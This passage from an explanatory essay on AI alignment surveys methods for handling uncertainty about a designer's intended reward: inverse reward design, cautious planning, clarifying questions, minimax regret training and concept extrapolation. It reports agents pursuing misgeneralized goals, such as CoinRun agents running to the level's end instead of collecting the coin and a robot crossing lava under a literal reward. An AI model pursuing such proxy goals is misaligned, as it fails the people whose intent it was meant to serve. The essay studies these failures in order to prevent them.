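A sound posterior can still leave very different goals in play. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, studied a robot whose evidence is a reward function that its designer has written. The designer, Alice, wants the robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward with that terrain in mind and never thinks of lava. Instead of treating her reward as the definition of what she wants, the robot treats it as evidence:

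P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true reward the robot would earn in the training environment by following the written reward, and β is how good Alice is at writing rewards. The training environment contains no lava, so V is the same whatever the true penalty for lava. Her reward therefore gives the robot no information about lava, even if it assigns lava a value of zero.

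The exact calculation requires summing over every reward Alice could have written. One of the study's approximations computes how the robot would behave in training under the reward she wrote, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as though she had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

To plan, the robot draws a sample of rewards from the posterior and takes the route whose worst score across the sample is highest. This is much more cautious than the rule with p, b and c, because it ignores how probable each reward is. The caution also depends on the sample size. A reward with a posterior probability of 1 percent has a 63 percent chance of appearing among 100 draws, and is almost certain to appear among 1,000.

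Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps in which 5 percent of the squares were lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally often crossed the lava, while the cautious robot reliably avoided it when given a sensor reading for each type of terrain. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed. It did nearly as well with only 50 raw measurements per square and no label for lava. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, since it had to find a simple reward that matched behaviour planned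 on the classifier's labels and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference behaviour that scores zero under every sampled reward, and the choice of reference can reverse what the robot does. Suppose the robot can cross strange ground or stay put. If staying put is the reference, it will cross only if all the sampled rewards favour crossing, but if crossing is the reference, it will cross unless they all favour staying. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the average behaviour in training as the reference, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

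The method reduces the damage from a goal that is too broad or omits something important. But the robot also avoids good surprises, and would avoid what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". The prior also has to include something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values and scored each value separately, it might not consider any reward that matches what Alice wants.

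Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much performance a learner loses by being cautious. They inferred rewards from five short demonstrations in each of 100 random grids, then compared policies that did best on average over the posterior with cautious policies that did best in its worst tenth. They ran the comparison with a slow method that samples the posterior almost exactly, their own faster approximation (QVIRL) and an older approximation (AVRIL).

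| Policy | Score under the true reward | Average score over the posterior | Average score in its worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact, ordinary | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Near-exact, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, ordinary | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, ordinary | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best possible under the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

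*Under the true reward, a random policy scores 0. The last two columns use the near-exact posterior for every policy.*

With the near-exact posterior, caution lowered the average score by about four points and raised the score in the worst tenth by about two, a gain that could be chance. With QVIRL, it lowered the average by seventeen points and raised the worst tenth by less than one, probably because the approximation is less accurate about the bad cases than about the average. Caution was most useful with AVRIL, which had the least accurate posterior. AVRIL was badly overconfident, with 90 percent intervals that contained the true reward only 52 percent of the time, and caution kept it from doing worse than random.

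The last row shows a drawback of judging policies only by their bad cases. The policy that is actually best enters squares that the demonstrations never covered, so it does poorly in the worst tenth of cases, and a sufficiently cautious planner would reject it.

QVIRL's advantage is that it scales to larger problems. Near-exact methods are too slow for anything much larger than these grids, whereas QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from the screen image. Designers can therefore keep a full posterior in settings where they previously had to use a single best guess.

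### Asking where the hypotheses disagree

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using such a posterior well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues built a system that does this. In their example, Alice adjusts a flight-booking agent until it picks the best flight on offer, a nonstop for $7. She forgets to penalise overnight flights and doesn't notice, because none of the better-looking options is overnight. The system can learn from her final reward which flight is best, but not how she ranks the others.

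The system therefore asks her to choose between two rewards, one favouring a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, and the system infers that she dislikes flying overnight. It selects each question by expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true reward. The subtraction rules out questions whose answers are hard to predict only because she would answer erratically.

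In simulations, small questions led to better decisions in new settings than the original method did after as few as five answers, even when the questions were chosen at random. Well-chosen questions did better still. But the simulated users answered just as the system's model assumed, including how often they made errors. The system also couldn't learn about features missing from the training environment, such as lava, so it would never have asked about them.

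The most informative question isn't always the most useful one. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the person wants only café A, a 30 percent chance that any café would do, and a 50 percent chance that any warm place would do. Café A is shut. Booking café B gains b if the person would accept it and loses 5b if not. Without asking, the assistant shouldn't book, because the expected gain is 0.8b − 0.2 × 5b = −0.2b.

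The answer to "Would the library do?" is equally likely to be yes or no, so it carries one bit of information. The answer to "Would café B do?" carries only 0.72 bits, because she will probably say yes. But a yes to either question makes it safe to book, and the chance of a yes is 80 percent for B and only 50 percent for the library. After a no about the library, the assistant would still be too unsure to book. The question about B is therefore worth 0.8b and the one about the library 0.5b.

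*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to assistants based on language models. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how well it could act after each answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result is better than the estimate for acting at once. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), by contrast, selects questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, though it also rules out questions that the agent could answer by looking something up.

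On simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' hidden preferences when it had seen examples of other users' preferences. A model given extra training for these tasks satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50 to 52 percent, about the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked an eleventh as many questions.

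On ambiguous factual questions, two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave answers about as good as REVOIR's, but with one of the models they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. REVOIR also asked less when users could correct it afterwards. In the decision rule, an easy correction makes c small, so acting first and being corrected later may be the easiest way to find out what someone wants. Giving an ordinary model more time to reason didn't have this effect. Above a low reasoning setting, it asked almost no questions and its answers didn't consistently improve.

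The users in these tests were language models, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead. Asking reduces both kinds of error, with fewer drawbacks than general caution, but it requires a person who is available, understands the case and can answer accurately. The system's hypotheses must also already include the one that the answer would support.

A training method can look for disagreements in a similar way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a simulated mouse that should find cheese, which is nearly always in the corner of its maze. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 99 percent of the possible reward, so ordinary training may leave this behaviour in place. If an adversary instead selects the mazes where the mouse's reward falls furthest short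 of the maximum, it will pick that 1 percent, where the mouse earns nothing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that nearly minimises its worst shortfall must also do nearly as well as possible in any later mixture of the same mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the wrong goal. The approach requires a reliable reward for the cases in which the candidate goals disagree, so somebody must already have decided whether the mouse should want the cheese or the corner.

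### Extending a goal on purpose

None of this helps much if a change separates the parts of what the woman wanted. Suppose café A moves across town and keeps its name, while its staff open a new café in the old building. "Only A" could now mean the name, the staff or the building. The narrowest hypothesis that fits her past visits requires all three, which no café in town now has.

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, call this model splintering. Features that always occurred together no longer do, so a concept based on them stops working. In their example, a police AI that still defined death as the heart stopping would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new circumstances while keeping as much of its meaning as possible, as doctors did when they began to define death by the loss of brain function.

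Sometimes a concept has only one sensible extension to a new case. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong gives the example of a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car. But the everyday idea of temperature has been extended in two ways, to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel. He proposes that a system should produce several candidate goals and use unlabelled data from the new setting to see which features can occur separately. If every training image shows two identical digits, one above the other, a classifier could rely on the top digit, the bottom digit or any curve in either. New images with a zero above a one show that the distinction to consider is between the top and bottom digits.

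*CoinRun* applies the idea to the video game in which agents learned to run to the right end of each level instead of getting the coin. An algorithm called ACE explored 50 altered levels without reward and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two. Another version showed a person one picture of success under each candidate, and the person picked the correct one.

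| Agent | Altered levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose | 71.7% |

The first row shows that an agent can often pick up the coin by accident, so ordinary training added less than four points. One answer from a person added six points to the prudent version's score. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on the true reward in the altered levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining misses came from a lack of skill.

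Averaging works well in this game because an agent can usually get the coin and then run to the end. If the candidates conflict, as "only A" and "any café" do when A is shut, averaging them equally is equivalent to using the decision rule with p = 0.5.

Extrapolation reduces the risk of keeping an old definition that has become too narrow or too broad. But the system needs experience of the new setting before it settles on a definition, and getting that experience is harmless in a video game but dangerous if the new terrain is lava. The right extension must also be among its candidates. ACE is proprietary, and *CoinRun* tests it in only one game, where two candidates were enough. Armstrong expects that a system trained on videos of happy people could identify real happiness as a candidate goal, because it explains the videos far more simply than most alternatives do, though he says he hasn't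 proved this. He also says it is easy to construct cases where extrapolation fails because there are too many options and a bad choice would do too much harm.
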